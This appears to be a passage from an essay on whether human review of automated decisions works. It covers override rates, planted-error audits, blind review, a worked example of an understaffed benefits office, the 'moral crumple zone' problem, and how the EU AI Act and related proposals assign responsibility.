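Suppose reviewers overturn six of every 1,000 recommendations, roughly the rate in Poland. If the program makes only six mistakes per 1,000, the reviewers may have caught them all. If it makes 100, they have missed at least 94. The override rate is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which one is true.

A high override rate is not conclusive either. A reviewer who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading any would overturn 100 of 1,000. If 100 of the recommendations were wrong, this reviewer would on average catch only ten of them and reject 90 correct ones. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with a program as a sign of automation. He objects that if a program needs constant overriding, its owner should improve it or stop using it. Frequent agreement is a good reason to investigate, but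 a quota of overrides would encourage reviewers to reject sound recommendations.

Baum and Laux explain why ordinary records are hard to interpret. An overseer who watches a system and rightly leaves it alone makes no difference to that output. To find out whether the overseer would have stopped a defective output, an auditor needs cases in which the right answer is known.

An auditor can mix invented files containing known mistakes into the reviewers' normal cases and count how many mistakes they catch. If the auditor plants 50, a team that catches 40 is providing a real safeguard and a team that catches five is not, even if both overturn less than 1% of their normal cases. The auditor should also include invented files with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

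The planted mistakes should resemble those the program makes. If all of them are absurd dates of birth, reviewers may pass the test but still miss a homeless person the program has misclassified. Reviewers can know that tests take place, as long as they can't tell which files are tests.

In a blind review, a second person decides a sample of real cases from the files alone, without seeing the program's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two decisions differ, a more experienced colleague examines the case, since the second reviewer may be wrong. The results show roughly how often the program errs and how many of its errors the first reviewer accepted. Reading 200 files at 12 minutes each takes 40 hours. If 20 of the recommendations are wrong, the program's true error rate is probably between about 6% and 15%.

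The same technique can improve everyday reviews. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of a program if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This takes longer than approving a suggestion already on the screen, so an organisation may want to keep it for decisions that are hard to reverse. It can then plant errors to check whether the technique has helped.

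### A benefits office with two reviewers

In a hypothetical benefits office, a program flags 240 payments a day as probably mistaken. Each flagged payment ends unless a reviewer overturns the flag the same day. The office's two reviewers each have 420 minutes a day, which leaves 3.5 minutes per case.

Reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, so the reviewers can read 70 files a day. The other 170 people lose their payments without anyone reading their files. Reading all 240 would take 2,880 minutes, which would require seven reviewers.

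The reviewers overturn two flags a day. Suppose blind review finds that 10% of the flags are wrong, or 24 a day. The reviewers would then be catching at most two of these, and fewer if either flag they overturned was correct. At least 22 people a day would therefore lose money they are entitled to.

Lack of time explains only part of this. If the reviewers chose 70 files at random and read them properly, they would find about seven wrong flags a day. They overturn only two, so perhaps they skim all 240 files instead, or perhaps their manager complains about overrides. If the manager is the reason, hiring five more reviewers might not help much.

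Now suppose that the program, the staff and the error rate stay the same, and only the legal effect of a flag changes.

| Effect of a flag | What happens to the 170 people whose files nobody reads that day | Is the control good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| It ends the payment unless a reviewer overturns it that day | They lose their payments | No |
| It suspends the payment until a reviewer has read the file | They wait without money, and more people join them every day | No, unless the office hires more reviewers or flags fewer cases |
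| It puts the file in a queue while the payment continues | They keep their payments | Probably, if tests show that the reviewers catch errors in the files they read |

If the flag only sets the order in which files are reviewed, the reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each file and decide 70 cases a day. The backlog grows by 850 files in a five-day week, but most of the cost falls on the office, which keeps making some payments it should have stopped. Staff whose involvement was only token can now protect people, because nobody loses a payment until a reviewer has read their file. For the same reason, it matters whether Lavender produced a list of approved targets or material for further investigation.

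Ordering a queue can still do harm. If the program always puts people from one district first, only they will face investigation, so somebody also has to check the ranking as a whole. If the queue consists of new applications, a low place can leave a person without money for months. The order then has a serious effect of its own, which careful reading at the end of the wait cannot prevent.

### Who takes the blame

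Suppose one of the wrongly stopped payments leads to an eviction. The office can truthfully say that a trained official had the power to prevent it. M. C. Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

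Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect face recognition match. The companies that had produced the system blamed its human operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The officers should have investigated properly, but the police leadership had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

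An employer could use Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in a similar way. It could appoint someone with all the listed abilities as overseer, then blame that person for whatever goes wrong. But the Act also requires employers to support their overseers, so giving an overseer 3.5 minutes for a 12-minute task is evidence against the employer.

A good reply to Elish's worry is that the law can place the main duties on the institution. Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the justification had received public review and approval. The EDPS likewise expects organisations to give reviewers enough time and decent working conditions, and to let them override the system without fear of consequences.

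Reviewers might take less care if only the institution were held responsible for mistakes. The law can avoid this by holding people responsible for what they could control. An official who had 12 minutes to review a case and never opened the file is at fault. If the official had only 3.5 minutes and a manager who complained about overrides, most of the fault lies with whoever set the workload and tolerated that manager.

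Green's proposal also has limits. An agency may write a persuasive justification for a bad system, and the public may approve a program that mainly harms an unpopular minority. Test results are harder to embellish than promises, especially if an outside auditor chooses the planted errors. Private companies don't usually need public approval for their software, so regulators and courts have to enforce their duties. For example, the California patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who signed the denials.

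Organisations should use planted errors mainly to test the review arrangement, not to find individuals to punish. If 18 of 20 reviewers miss the same mistake, disciplining them will not fix the screen, training or workload that caused it. The organisation should have to stop relying on the reviewers as a safeguard, correct the cause, and test them again until they pass.
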